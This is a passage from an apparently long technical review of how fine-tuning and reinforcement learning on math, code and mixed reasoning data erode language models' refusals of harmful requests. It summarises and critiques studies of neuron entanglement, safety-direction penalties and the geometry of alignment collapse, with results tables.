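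Length can't explain the gaps, because the two versions are about equally long. Yan and colleagues also split the data by sentence complexity, formal wording, word length and word count, then repeated the training on each part. Whichever part they used, the harmful-response rate was 39% to 43% after training on the control solutions and 63% to 71% after training on the effort-minimizing ones, so none of these surface features explains much of the difference.

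One reason not to apply these numbers to ordinary math data is that GPT-4o-mini was instructed to inject a "misbehavior style", including overconfidence and shortcuts based on bias. Training on insecure code can make models behave badly in general, and training on slightly dishonest math solutions might have a similar effect. Yan and colleagues argue that their data are different because the answers are correct and nothing in them is harmful, but a milder version of the effect is still possible.

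The other reason is that the comparison doesn't include a run on the unedited long solutions. For the four dense models, the average change was about −3 points with the cleaned solutions and +13 with the careless ones, so the change with unedited ones could be anywhere between the two.

### The same patterns without any training

Style also matters when the weights don't change. Yan and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a sentence that committed it to either following or avoiding an effort-minimizing pattern. The effort-minimizing sentence led to more harmful answers in 19 of 24 combinations of model and pattern, by about 10 points on average. But the sentences that called for care also raised the harmful-response rate, by 27 to 47 points in Mistral-7B. Perhaps any sentence in that position keeps the model from refusing when it normally would.

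The thinking switch in the Qwen3 models is a cleaner test. Across four models, the harmful-response rate on HEx-PHI was 6 to 15 points higher with thinking on than with it off. Yan and colleagues traced part of this difference to attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. When thinking is off, the input still contains the markers for a reasoning trace, but nothing between them. Certain heads draw on that empty space as the model starts its answer. Disabling these heads weakened the internal signal for refusal more than disabling random heads did.

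After GSM8K training, these heads in Qwen3-4B drew on the empty space almost as often as before, but the refusal signal there was 44% weaker. The training therefore seems to have changed the information the heads get from that position, while leaving their connection to it in place.

### Neurons that serve both math and refusals

Yan and colleagues propose that solving word problems affects refusals because the two compete for the same neurons, the units whose activations make up a model's internal state.

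To find the neurons most involved in refusing, the researchers copied each HEx-PHI request and added an openly malicious sentence to the copy, such as a plan to make money from stolen data. Models refuse these copies much more often. For Qwen3-4B, the harmful-response rate fell from 22.9% to 5%. For each pair, they recorded every neuron's highest activation on both versions and listed the neurons whose activation rose the most. They then kept the neurons that appeared on every list.

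Setting these neurons to zero raised the harmful-response rate by 13.3 points on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2. Math accuracy fell by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for the random neurons. These results fit the idea of shared neurons, but they could also mean that the method picks out unusually active neurons, which would matter for almost any task. Random neurons matched for activity would have been a better control.

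Their measure of entanglement, the reciprocal activation shift, combines two changes that happen during training. Write a₀ for a neuron's activation before training and a₁ for its activation afterward. For harmful requests, they look at neurons whose activation shrinks:

δ⁻ = (1/n) Σ |(a₀ − a₁) / a₁ · a₀|, over neurons with a₀ > a₁

For math problems, they look at neurons whose activation grows:

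δ⁺ = (1/n) Σ |(a₁ − a₀) / a₀ · a₁|, over neurons with a₁ > a₀

Here n is the number of neurons in the set. A neuron that falls from 3 to 2 on harmful requests adds 1.5 to the first sum. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

RAS = 2 δ⁻ δ⁺ / (δ⁻ + δ⁺)

The harmonic mean of δ⁻ and δ⁺ is high only if both are high. If δ⁻ is 0.2 and δ⁺ is 0.6, the score is 0.3, and if either is zero, the score is zero. However, the two changes don't have to occur in the same neurons. The score would be just as high if half of the set shrank on harmful requests while the other half grew on math.

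Yan and colleagues computed the score at eight points during GSM8K training and correlated it with the rise in harmful answers:

| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, safety-critical neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Growth on math only (δ⁺) | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
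| Shrinkage on harmful requests only (δ⁻) | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| Overall drift (KL divergence) | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |

Their score has the best average correlation, but with only eight points, a correlation needs to be about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Qwen3-4B is well above that threshold, two models are right at it and Phi3.5-Mini is far below it. The eight points also aren't independent, because they are stages of one training run and many things rise together as training goes on. Growth on math alone does almost as well on average, and better in OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B. Shrinkage on harmful requests, the part of the score that should reflect lost safety, predicts almost nothing by itself.

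The score was also higher in all four dense models after training on effort-minimizing solutions than after training on control solutions. This was true even of OLMo2-1B, whose harmful answers increased no more with the effort-minimizing solutions than with the control ones, so a higher score doesn't always come with a greater loss of safety.

Evidence from another group suggests that reasoning and safety share at most some of their neurons. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) located the neurons most important for reasoning and switched them off. A classifier reading the model's activations could then barely tell good reasoning from bad, but it still separated safe from unsafe requests almost perfectly. If reasoning and safety relied on the same neurons, both should have suffered, although the test measured whether the model recognized harm, not whether it refused.

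### Penalizing movement away from refusal

In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues followed up on this work with a different way of separating refusals from reasoning. Even if the two use the same neurons, they may use different combinations of them. For example, a model could encode its decision to refuse in the sum of two neurons' activations and the quality of its reasoning in their difference. Switching off either neuron would then harm both refusals and reasoning, but one could still hold the sum steady while the difference changes.

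As described earlier, they found that the direction for better reasoning points slightly away from the direction for refusing. They then tried to stop training from moving the model along the refusal direction. For layer l, let s_l be a direction of length 1 that points from complying to refusing. The displacement is

d_l = ⟨h_l(after) − h_l(before), s_l⟩

where h_l is the layer's activation with and without the training so far. The Safety-Direction Penalty adds the average squared displacement over a chosen set of layers M to the usual training error:

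L = L_SFT + γ · (1/|M|) Σ d_l²

The weight γ was 0.5 in the main runs. For example, displacements of −3 and 1 in two layers have an average square of 5, which gives a penalty of 2.5. Squaring the displacements penalizes movement in either direction. The method needs no safety examples during training, but computing the direction beforehand requires 520 harmful requests with sample refusals and compliances.

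By a keyword count in which categories overlap, 55% of their 10,000 mixed training examples involve math, 31% code and 34% general reasoning. These are the results for two Qwen2.5 chat models, in percent:

| Model | Measure | Before training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 |
| 3B | Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
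| 3B | Competition math (AIME 2024) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 7B | Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| 7B | Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| 7B | Competition math (AIME 2024) | 10.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |

The penalty brought harmful answers back to about their original level. It also restored the models' scores on a large multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Reasoning stayed close to its original level, but the training hadn't improved it much even without the penalty.

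In the 7B model, the penalty seems to have worked largely by undoing what the model learned from the data. The model wrote a reasoning trace for 60% of the harmful requests after ordinary training, but for 18% with the penalty. When it did write a trace, its answer was harmful about as often as before (42% against 39%). The 3B model's results are more encouraging, since it wrote a trace every time and only 10% of those answers were harmful, down from 42%.

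Zhu and colleagues needed some trial and error to choose which layers to penalize. Five layers were enough for the 7B model, and extending the penalty to nine raised harmful answers from 11.3% to 19.3%. For the 3B model, penalizing seven layers left harmful answers at 18.7% because later layers kept changing, so the researchers had to extend the penalty to fourteen. They used HEx-PHI both to decide when to widen the penalty and to report the results, which probably makes the final figures look better than they would on new prompts.

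The effect of the penalty's weight is also erratic. The 3B model gave harmful answers 7.7% of the time with a weight of 0.01, 18.0% with 0.1, 10.0% with 0.5 and 13.3% with 5. If the penalty worked as the theory describes, a weight of 0.1 should protect more than 0.01. All of these runs used the same random seed, so repeating them with other seeds would show how much of the variation is noise.

### Why a safe start may not last

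Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a check at the start of math training isn't enough to avoid this damage, even if it shows that the training doesn't push the weights toward less safety.

The argument has three conditions. First, safety depends strongly on a few directions in weight space. Second, the new task's gradient is initially almost orthogonal to those directions, so the first steps barely move the weights along them. Third, the gradient turns toward those directions as the weights change.

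A toy model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose that refusals depend only on y, and that the error on the new task is

½(x − 1)² + xy

Training starts at x = 0 and y = 0. The slope of the error there is −1 for x and 0 for y, so the first step changes only x. But the slope for y equals x, so y starts to fall once x has grown. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. If the loss of safety is ½λy², where λ is how sensitive refusals are to y, then it is about λt⁴/8.

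Springer and colleagues prove a general version. Let g be the gradient at the start and H the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Then the weights after time t have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

If g has almost no component in the safety-sensitive directions, the first term does no harm there. The second term can, and it grows with the square of the training time. Since the safety loss grows with the square of the movement, the loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the training time. At the fourth-power rate, doubling the training time would do sixteen times the damage, so safety would seem to change little at first and then collapse suddenly.

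The proof covers only the early part of training, so it doesn't describe whole runs like those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, in which safety fell for two passes and then recovered. It also measures safety by the probability of the ideal answers, not by the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

The experiments support parts of the argument. Springer and colleagues confirmed the first condition on two small models. They also computed an overlap score, which measures how far training has moved the weights along the sensitive directions. With full tuning, the score was much lower for 100 GSM8K problems than for sets of bad medical advice or openly harmful answers. But the score did not identify the 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method ranks as most dangerous, and it didn't track harmfulness under low-rank tuning. The third condition, the turning of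 the gradient, is the new part of the theory, but they didn't measure it because doing so takes too much computation.

Results from Guo and colleagues are at least consistent with the claim. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety at the start of training. The rate of harmful answers still rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, though random examples raised it further, to 76.2%.

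Both the penalty and this theory depend on being able to isolate the directions that matter for safety. The case study *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* disputes that this is possible for directions in the weights. If safety and general ability share those directions, a constraint that protects one will also limit the other.

### What a wider reasoning corpus would change

These experiments don't compare math alone with a blend of math, code and science, but they do change what to expect from a blend. Logic puzzles did at least as much damage as word problems, which suggests that the subject isn't the problem and that replacing half of the math with something else may not halve the exposure. A corpus that adds logic, code and science traces to math may just contain more of what weakens refusals.

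Style depends more on who wrote the solutions than on the subject. A mixed corpus whose traces all come from one careless teacher would have the same fault throughout. Cleaning the solutions might help more than adding other subjects to the corpus, since harmful answers fell in five of the eight models that Yan and colleagues trained on cleaned math. Testing the same edits on code and science traces would show whether that result carries over.

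Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They trained one copy of the 3B Qwen model on the mixed corpus and another on 10,000 examples from MetaMathQA, which is all math, using the same learning rate and number of passes. Harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 12.7% with math alone and to 20.3% with the mixed corpus. On 300 prompts, the increase with math alone could easily be chance, but the gap between the two trained models probably isn't.

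The narrow corpus was safer here, probably because its solutions don't include a marked-off reasoning trace, while every example in the mixed corpus does. In the model trained on the mixed corpus, 41.7% of the responses with a trace were harmful, compared with 1.9% of those without one. The 14B model, which didn't become less safe, wrote a trace for only one of the 300 requests. These figures suggest that whether a corpus teaches a model to think at length matters more than how many subjects it covers. They don't prove that the trace causes the harm, because the model may be more likely to write a trace for requests it would have answered anyway.

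The geometric theory doesn't favor either kind of corpus. For an equal mixture of math and code, the gradient is the average of the two gradients, and so is the matrix H. The term that bends the path becomes

¼ (H_math g_math + H_code g_code + H_math g_code + H_code g_math)

The last two products arise only in the mixture, and nobody has measured them. If they are close to zero and the first two are equal, the mixture bends the path half as much as math does, and the early safety loss is a quarter as large. If they point the same way as the others, the advantage disappears, and if they are large enough, the mixture is worse than either subject alone.

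Diluting the reasoning data with general instructions may not be safer, because the collapse that Guo and colleagues found after 100 harmless examples came from general instruction data. Making one of their damaged Llama models begin each answer with an apology cut its harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. Much of the damage to that model's refusals was therefore in how it opened its answers, and math, code and chat data can all change those openings.

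## Reinforcement learning on math, code and mixed tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers, so the training text stays close to what the model would have written anyway. Fraser and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduces safety much less when the model wrote the training answers itself, which is a reason to expect RLVR to weaken refusals less than SFT on answers from other sources. Most of the evidence supports this, although several of the models that kept their refusals also learned very little math. The differences between math, code and mixed tasks are smaller and less certain than the difference between RLVR and SFT.

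The most common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each problem several times, and GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. If the answers earn rewards r₁ to r_G, answer i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is about +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that problem don't change the model. Many recipes also penalize drift from the starting model. None of this involves harmful requests, so any change in refusals is a side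 effect.

### Math with and without code

In the closest test of math-only against mixed data, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 math problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both runs lasted 200 steps at the same learning rate. Each step used 512 problems, and the model wrote 16 answers of up to 16,384 tokens to each problem. A math answer earned a reward if its final result was correct, and a program's reward was the share of ten tests it passed.

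They also gave the math-only training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google. For comparison, they trained both models by SFT on 40,000 math solutions written by Qwen3-32B.

The refusal tests are WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak. The harmful requests in WildJailbreak are disguised. IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. Higher scores are better on every test in the table.

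| Model | Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | None | 74.0 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Math RL | 66.3 | 21.0 | 59.6 | 87.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Math and code RL | 70.6 | 24.7 | 56.7 | 88.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Math SFT | 24.5 | 3.9 | 22.0 | 87.7 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | None | 77.1 | 27.3 | 69.3 | 80.9 | 25.9 |
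| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Math RL | 75.9 | 25.6 | 68.1 | 82.9 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Math SFT | 48.9 | 6.2 | 23.9 | 80.3 | 31.4 |

The Qwen model lost about half as much safety when its training included code as well as math than when it trained on math alone. Its WildGuardTest score fell by 3.4 points instead of 7.7, and its WildJailbreak score by 4.7 instead of 8.4.

The mixed run's smaller share of math is unlikely to explain its smaller loss. If the training software drew problems at random, about one in eleven was a coding problem, so the mixed run contained about 9% less math. That should reduce a 7.7-point loss by less than one point, but the mixed run's loss was 4.3 points smaller. The mixed model also improved more on competition math than the math-only model did, so it didn't keep its refusals by learning less.

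The result could still be noise, because Cheng and colleagues trained one model per condition and don't say how many prompts the safety tests had. The losses after math-only training would exceed sampling error on a test of about 300 prompts, but the gaps between the two trained models would exceed it only with about 1,000. Even with that many prompts, a second pair of runs with different random seeds might reverse the order of the two models.

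Adding code to the training data didn't prevent losses in other skills. On IFEval, the mixed model lost 9.5 points and the math-only model lost 6.6. On a test of tool use, the original model scored 30.9, the math-only model 22.7 and the mixed model 20.6. One prompt in that test asks for facts about axolotls. The original model issued a single correct request to the tool. The math-only model issued the same request, then made up more of the conversation and repeated it, so the response was marked wrong. A refusal followed by made-up conversation might also be marked wrong on a safety test. But the mixed model did worse on the tool-use test and still lost fewer refusals than the math-only model, so this probably isn't the main reason refusals were lost.

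A bigger limitation is that Qwen3-14B-Base is a pretrained model that hasn't been through the later stages in which developers teach refusals. It refuses fairly often anyway, perhaps because its pretraining text included chats with assistants, but those refusals may be easier or harder to lose than trained ones. Gemma-3-12B-IT had that later training and lost only 1.2 and 1.7 points after math RL. However, it gained just 2 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on the AIME, so it may have kept its refusals because the training hardly changed it. Cheng and colleagues didn't train Gemma on math and code together, which is the test that would matter most to developers.

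### Imitating solutions to the same kind of problem

The SFT scores look far worse, with the Qwen model's score on WildGuardTest falling from 74.0 to 24.5. Part of that drop may come from the test settings. Cheng and colleagues let the SFT models write reasoning traces but limited each response on the safety tests to 4,096 tokens, while the training examples could be four times as long. A response cut off in the middle of its trace contains no refusal, and a classifier may well count it as compliance.

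They don't report how many responses hit the token limit. Their other tests suggest that cut-off answers were common, though not the only problem. On two tests with the same limit, the Qwen SFT model scored 0.0 on science questions (down from 42.2) and 4.1 on tool use (down from 30.9). But it also scored 0.0 on HaluEval, which asks for a yes or no and allowed 32,768 tokens. With that much room, the model more likely failed to answer in the required form. The 24.5 therefore probably combines lost refusals with missing or malformed answers, and counting only the finished responses would show how much each contributed.

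The learning rate for SFT was also 50 times higher than for RL, so the comparison isn't purely one of imitation against reward.

The math problems came from an earlier project. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math questions in three ways: RL with the correct answers as the reward, SFT on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote in its thinking mode, and SFT on solutions it wrote with thinking off. They didn't measure refusals, but they tested other abilities that math training might damage. The last column averages IFEval with tests of conversation, common sense about time, and spotting false statements.

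| Training | MATH500 | IFEval | Average of four non-reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 69.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, thinking on | 85.0 | 42.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, thinking off | 77.2 | 41.4 | 29.0 |
| RL | 87.8 | 70.0 | 53.2 |

RL improved math the most and did not lower scores on these tests. Both kinds of SFT lowered IFEval scores by about 27 points, so long traces can't fully explain why SFT weakens other behaviors.

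Huan and colleagues also measured how far each model's token probabilities had drifted from the original model's. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT with thinking off. When the models were asked to write a resignation email to a boss, only 14 tokens in the RL model's reply differed from the original model's top choices, compared with 158 in an SFT model's. Many of those 158 were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which belong in a reasoning trace.

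Their measure of internal change is less clear-cut. On the non-reasoning tests, the average shift in activations was nearly the same for the RL model (36.9) and SFT with thinking on (38.2), but it was 113.7 for SFT with thinking off. Apparently, a model's behavior can get much worse even when its activations shift about as little as they do under RL.

RL's effect on instruction following differed between these two projects. Huan and colleagues saw IFEval scores rise by 0.8 points, while Cheng and colleagues saw them fall by 6.6 points, though both started from the same model and used math problems from the same source. Cheng and colleagues' model also scored only 33.1% on the 2024 AIME after 200 steps, compared with 55.7% for Huan and colleagues' model. Differences in the training recipe or the test setup therefore changed IFEval scores by more than adding code did.

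The RL model from Huan and colleagues is also the UniReason model in Yong and Bach's survey, which compared it with a Qwen3 chat model. But Huan and colleagues trained UniReason from the base model, which never had the chat model's safety training. UniReason's high rate of harmful answers in the survey is therefore poor evidence that RL on math removes refusals.

### Five kinds of task on Olmo 3

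The Olmo 3 family includes five RL-Zero models, which allow a wider comparison. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or preference tuning first. They trained one model on math, one on code, one on following precise instructions, one on general requests and one on a mixture.

Latif and colleagues tested all five on SORRY-Bench and on AILuminate, a set of 1,200 harmful prompts. A Claude model judged the final answers. They also ran SORRY-Bench's own fulfillment judge. These are the shares of harmful or fulfilling answers, in percent:

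| RL data | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| General requests | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |
| Math | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| Code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| Mixed | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |
| Precise instructions | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The mixed model gave fewer harmful answers than the math or code model in all three columns. Its rate on SORRY-Bench was 20.2%, compared with an average of 31.7% for the four single-domain models. But the safest of the five models was trained on a single narrow skill and the least safe on the broadest requests, so the range of subjects doesn't explain the differences in safety.

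The reward may matter more. A program can check whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs, but not whether a reply to a general request is good, so a language model usually judges those replies. A judge that scores helpful answers higher could train a model to comply with any request. That would fit the 55.7%, although nobody has tested it on these models.

Whether math or code did worse on SORRY-Bench depends on the judge. With the Claude model as judge, math was worse by 9.4 points, more than sampling error would explain with 436 prompts. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, code was worse by 3.2 points, which could easily be chance.

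Latif and colleagues warn that these released models differ in training data and objectives, so the figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. They also gave the base model plain text to continue but put the requests to the RL-Zero models in a chat format, which makes comparisons with the base model less reliable. The chat format alone could change how often a model refuses, and could even explain why math appears to have made the model slightly safer on SORRY-Bench and slightly less safe on AILuminate.

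The base model never learned to refuse reliably, so the five models mainly show what habits each kind of reward creates. Olmo 3's main models are better evidence about whether RL removes trained refusals, because they learned to refuse before their final training stage, which was RL on several subjects. During that stage, the rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 12.2% to 7.6% for the Think model and from 5.3% to 3.9% for the Instruct model. On AILuminate, it fell from 18.2% to 15.3% for Think and rose from 8.9% to 9.8% for Instruct. Mixed RL did no clear damage to either model, but there is no math-only version to compare them with.

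### Math and code on chat models

Cho, Song and colleagues came closer to that comparison in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has safety training, with RLVR on math and compared it with CodeR1, which another group had made from the same model with RLVR on code. They also tested a 32B chat model and several models without chat training.

Their safety test combined five sets of harmful prompts, 1,418 in all, and a classifier called HarmBench judged the answers. They added "Let's think step by step" to every prompt. The table pools the rates they report for each set, in percent:

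| Starting model | RL data | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Math | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Math | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety on both math and code. They report an average change of −3.2 points across these runs, compared with +24.8 points for two 32B models that other groups trained by SFT on mixed reasoning traces.

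All of the average improvement comes from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model that already answered most harmful requests. The other four models all became slightly more harmful. For the 32B chat model, the increase is too large to be chance. On BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets, its harmfulness rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

The math-trained and code-trained versions of the 7B chat model differ by 1.7 points, which is within sampling error. Different groups trained them with different recipes, so even a larger gap would be hard to attribute to training on math or code. Neither kind of training damaged refusals nearly as much as SFT often does.

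The models also learned very little in these runs. The 7B model trained on math scored a point lower than before on both GSM8K and MATH500. The 32B model rose from 13.3% to 16.7% on the 2024 AIME, which means it solved one more of the 30 problems. The two SFT models, which started from the same 32B chat model, reached 53.3% and 60.0%. RL may reduce refusals less than SFT for the same amount of learning, but Cho and colleagues' runs can't establish that. The Qwen base model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment learned a lot of math from RL, and its refusal rate fell by about 8 points.

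### Safety drift as a covariance

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why RLVR might leave safety unchanged. They assume that the model first picks a path, meaning a general way of responding to the prompt, and then writes the answer. Path r leads to a correct answer with probability g(r) and to a safe one with probability s(r). Training can change how often the model picks each path, but not g or s.

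RLVR maximizes the reward minus β times the drift from the starting model. The best solution multiplies each path's original probability by the weight

w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The average safety of the answers then changes by

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Both the covariance and the mean use the original probabilities. Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof shows that the two sides are equal.

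In an invented example with two equally likely paths and β at about 0.91, a path that always succeeds gets a weight of 3 and a path that never succeeds gets a weight of 1.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of a safe answer | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Weight | 3 | 1 |
| Probability after | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Before training, 80% of answers are safe. Afterward, the share is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.0, or 70%. The formula gives the same 10-point drop. The mean of s times w is 1.4 and the product of their means is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the covariance is −0.2. Dividing by the mean weight of 2 gives −0.10. If both paths were equally safe, the covariance would be zero and safety wouldn't change.

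Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward makes success and safety independent, for instance by giving no reward outside the target task. When they aren't independent, a second result limits the change in safety to the square root of the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the path probabilities have moved. In the example, that limit is 50 points, five times the actual change.

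However, the result covers only prompts from the training data, because Cho and colleagues derive it by finding the best path probabilities separately for each training prompt. On a math problem, nearly every path is safe, so the covariance is close to zero regardless of what RLVR does on other prompts. A request for malware isn't in a math dataset, so it affects neither the reward nor the penalty for drift, and any response to it is equally compatible with the best solution. In practice, the model's response to such a request still changes, because the same weights produce the answers to both kinds of prompt.

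A developer could make the theorem cover harmful requests by adding them to the training data and giving every answer to them a reward of zero. Only the penalty for drift would then apply to them, and it would be very weak at the β of 0.0001 used in the 7B runs. Such a small β also makes the theory a poor description of the math training itself, because a path whose success rate is 0.1 percentage points higher gets about 22,000 times the weight. A model trained to the optimum would almost always take its most successful path on each problem, but real runs stop long before that.

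### How training on one prompt changes another

Cheng and colleagues tackle the problem that this theory leaves out. They too divide a response into a choice of strategy and its execution, but they let training on one prompt affect others. The model represents each prompt x as a list of features φ(x). For a new prompt x′ and a training prompt xᵢ, they define the overlap as

c(x′, xᵢ) = ⟨φ(x′), φ(xᵢ)⟩ / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

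The overlap is 1 if the two lists are identical, 0 if they have nothing in common, and negative if they point in opposing directions. Cheng and colleagues prove that after any amount of training, the probability of strategy z on the new prompt is proportional to

π₀(z | x′) · Πᵢ [πₜ(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

Here π₀ is the model before training, πₜ is the model after training, and Π is the product over all training prompts. Each training prompt therefore contributes its own change in preferences, scaled by its overlap.

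Cheng and colleagues developed the theory for problem solving, but it extends to refusals. Suppose a model can either refuse a harmful request or work on it, and it refuses 80% of the time, so the odds of refusing are 4 to 1. Suppose also that training on a math problem multiplies the odds of working on that problem by 16. If the math problem's overlap with the harmful request is 0.5, the training multiplies the odds of working on the harmful request by the square root of 16, which is 4. The odds become even, and the model refuses half the time.

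Now add a coding problem that has the same effect on its own prompt. The outcome depends on the sign of its overlap with the harmful request:

| Training data | Overlap of the coding problem | Refusals of the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% |
| Math | – | 50% |
| Math and code | 0.25 | 33% |
| Math and code | 0 | 50% |
| Math and code | −0.25 | 67% |

Adding a domain can therefore increase the harm, leave it unchanged or partly undo it. The improvement with code in Cheng and colleagues' experiment would fit a negative overlap between coding problems and the safety-test requests, but they didn't measure overlaps for harmful requests.

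If the theory is right, a small amount of code may only delay the loss of refusals. With a negligible drift penalty and unlimited training, only the strategies with the greatest total support survive. A strategy's support on a new prompt is the sum of the overlaps of all the training prompts on which it is valid. Refusing never solves a math or coding problem, so its support is zero. In the last row of the table, the support for working on the request is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is still positive, so refusals would eventually disappear despite the code. With 48,000 math problems and 5,000 coding problems, the average coding problem would need a negative overlap nearly ten times as strong as the average math problem's positive overlap to prevent this.

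There is some evidence that RL changes strategies in the way the theory requires. Cheng and colleagues had a language model label the methods in 16 answers to each of 240 reasoning questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after math RL. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though a larger sample might have included it.

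Adding code to RL training can even make a model lose a useful coding strategy. One contest problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its solutions sorted the list first. After RL on math and code, the model failed all 1,024 times because every program it wrote was too slow. Its success rate on a single attempt still rose from 19.7% to 31.6% across all 377 problems. If RL on code can make a model worse at one coding problem and better at most others, its effect on refusals could also vary from one harmful request to the next.

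The proof relies on simplifications that real training violates. It holds the features fixed, while RL changes them. It also requires the training prompts' features to be linearly independent. If the features are the activations of a single layer, they can't be, because Qwen3-14B has 5,120 activations per layer and the dataset has 48,000 math problems.

Cheng and colleagues prove a less favorable result for SFT than for RL. RL strengthens every strategy that leads to a correct answer and keeps the model's original preferences among those that survive. SFT strengthens only the strategies in the examples, so the damage depends on how well the teacher's habits match the student's. The teacher here was a Qwen model. Consistent with this result, the Gemma student got worse on all 14 tests outside math, while the Qwen student got worse on ten. But the Qwen student lost more on refusals, dropping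 49.5 points on WildGuardTest compared with 28.2 for the Gemma student. Unless answers cut off at the length limit distorted the Qwen score much more than the Gemma score, a familiar teacher did not protect the Qwen student's refusals.

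## How widely the loss spreads across kinds of harm and languages

Measuring how widely a safety loss spreads requires separate results for each kind of harm, but most groups publish only totals. Cho and colleagues come closer than most by reporting results for five sets of harmful prompts. Alongside their reinforcement learning runs, they tested s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, which other groups had made from the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by SFT on long reasoning traces.

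### Counting the test sets that got worse

These are the shares of harmful answers, in percent, according to the HarmBench classifier. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Test set | Prompts | Before | s1.1-32B | OpenThinker-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (many kinds of harm) | 1,000 | 9.9 (0.9) | 50.3 (1.6) | 27.5 (1.4) |
| Hate speech | 178 | 6.7 (1.9) | 20.2 (3.0) | 5.6 (1.7) |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 5.0 (3.4) | 30.0 (7.2) | 5.0 (3.4) |
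| Physical safety | 100 | 16.0 (3.7) | 29.0 (4.5) | 35.0 (4.8) |
| General harmful questions | 100 | 10.0 (3.0) | 45.0 (5.0) | 33.0 (4.7) |

A rise counts toward breadth if it exceeds sampling error. At the usual 95% level, it has to be more than 1.96 times

√(SE_before² + SE_after²)

The rise closest to its threshold is s1.1-32B's on physical safety. The rate rose by 13 points, with a standard error of √(3.7² + 4.5²), or 5.8 points, so the threshold is 11.4 points and the rise counts. The model's other four rises exceed their thresholds by wider margins. OpenThinker-32B got worse on BeaverTails, physical safety and general questions, but not on hate speech or controversial topics. So s1.1-32B has a breadth of five in five and an average rise of 25.4 points, compared with three in five and 11.7 points for OpenThinker-32B.

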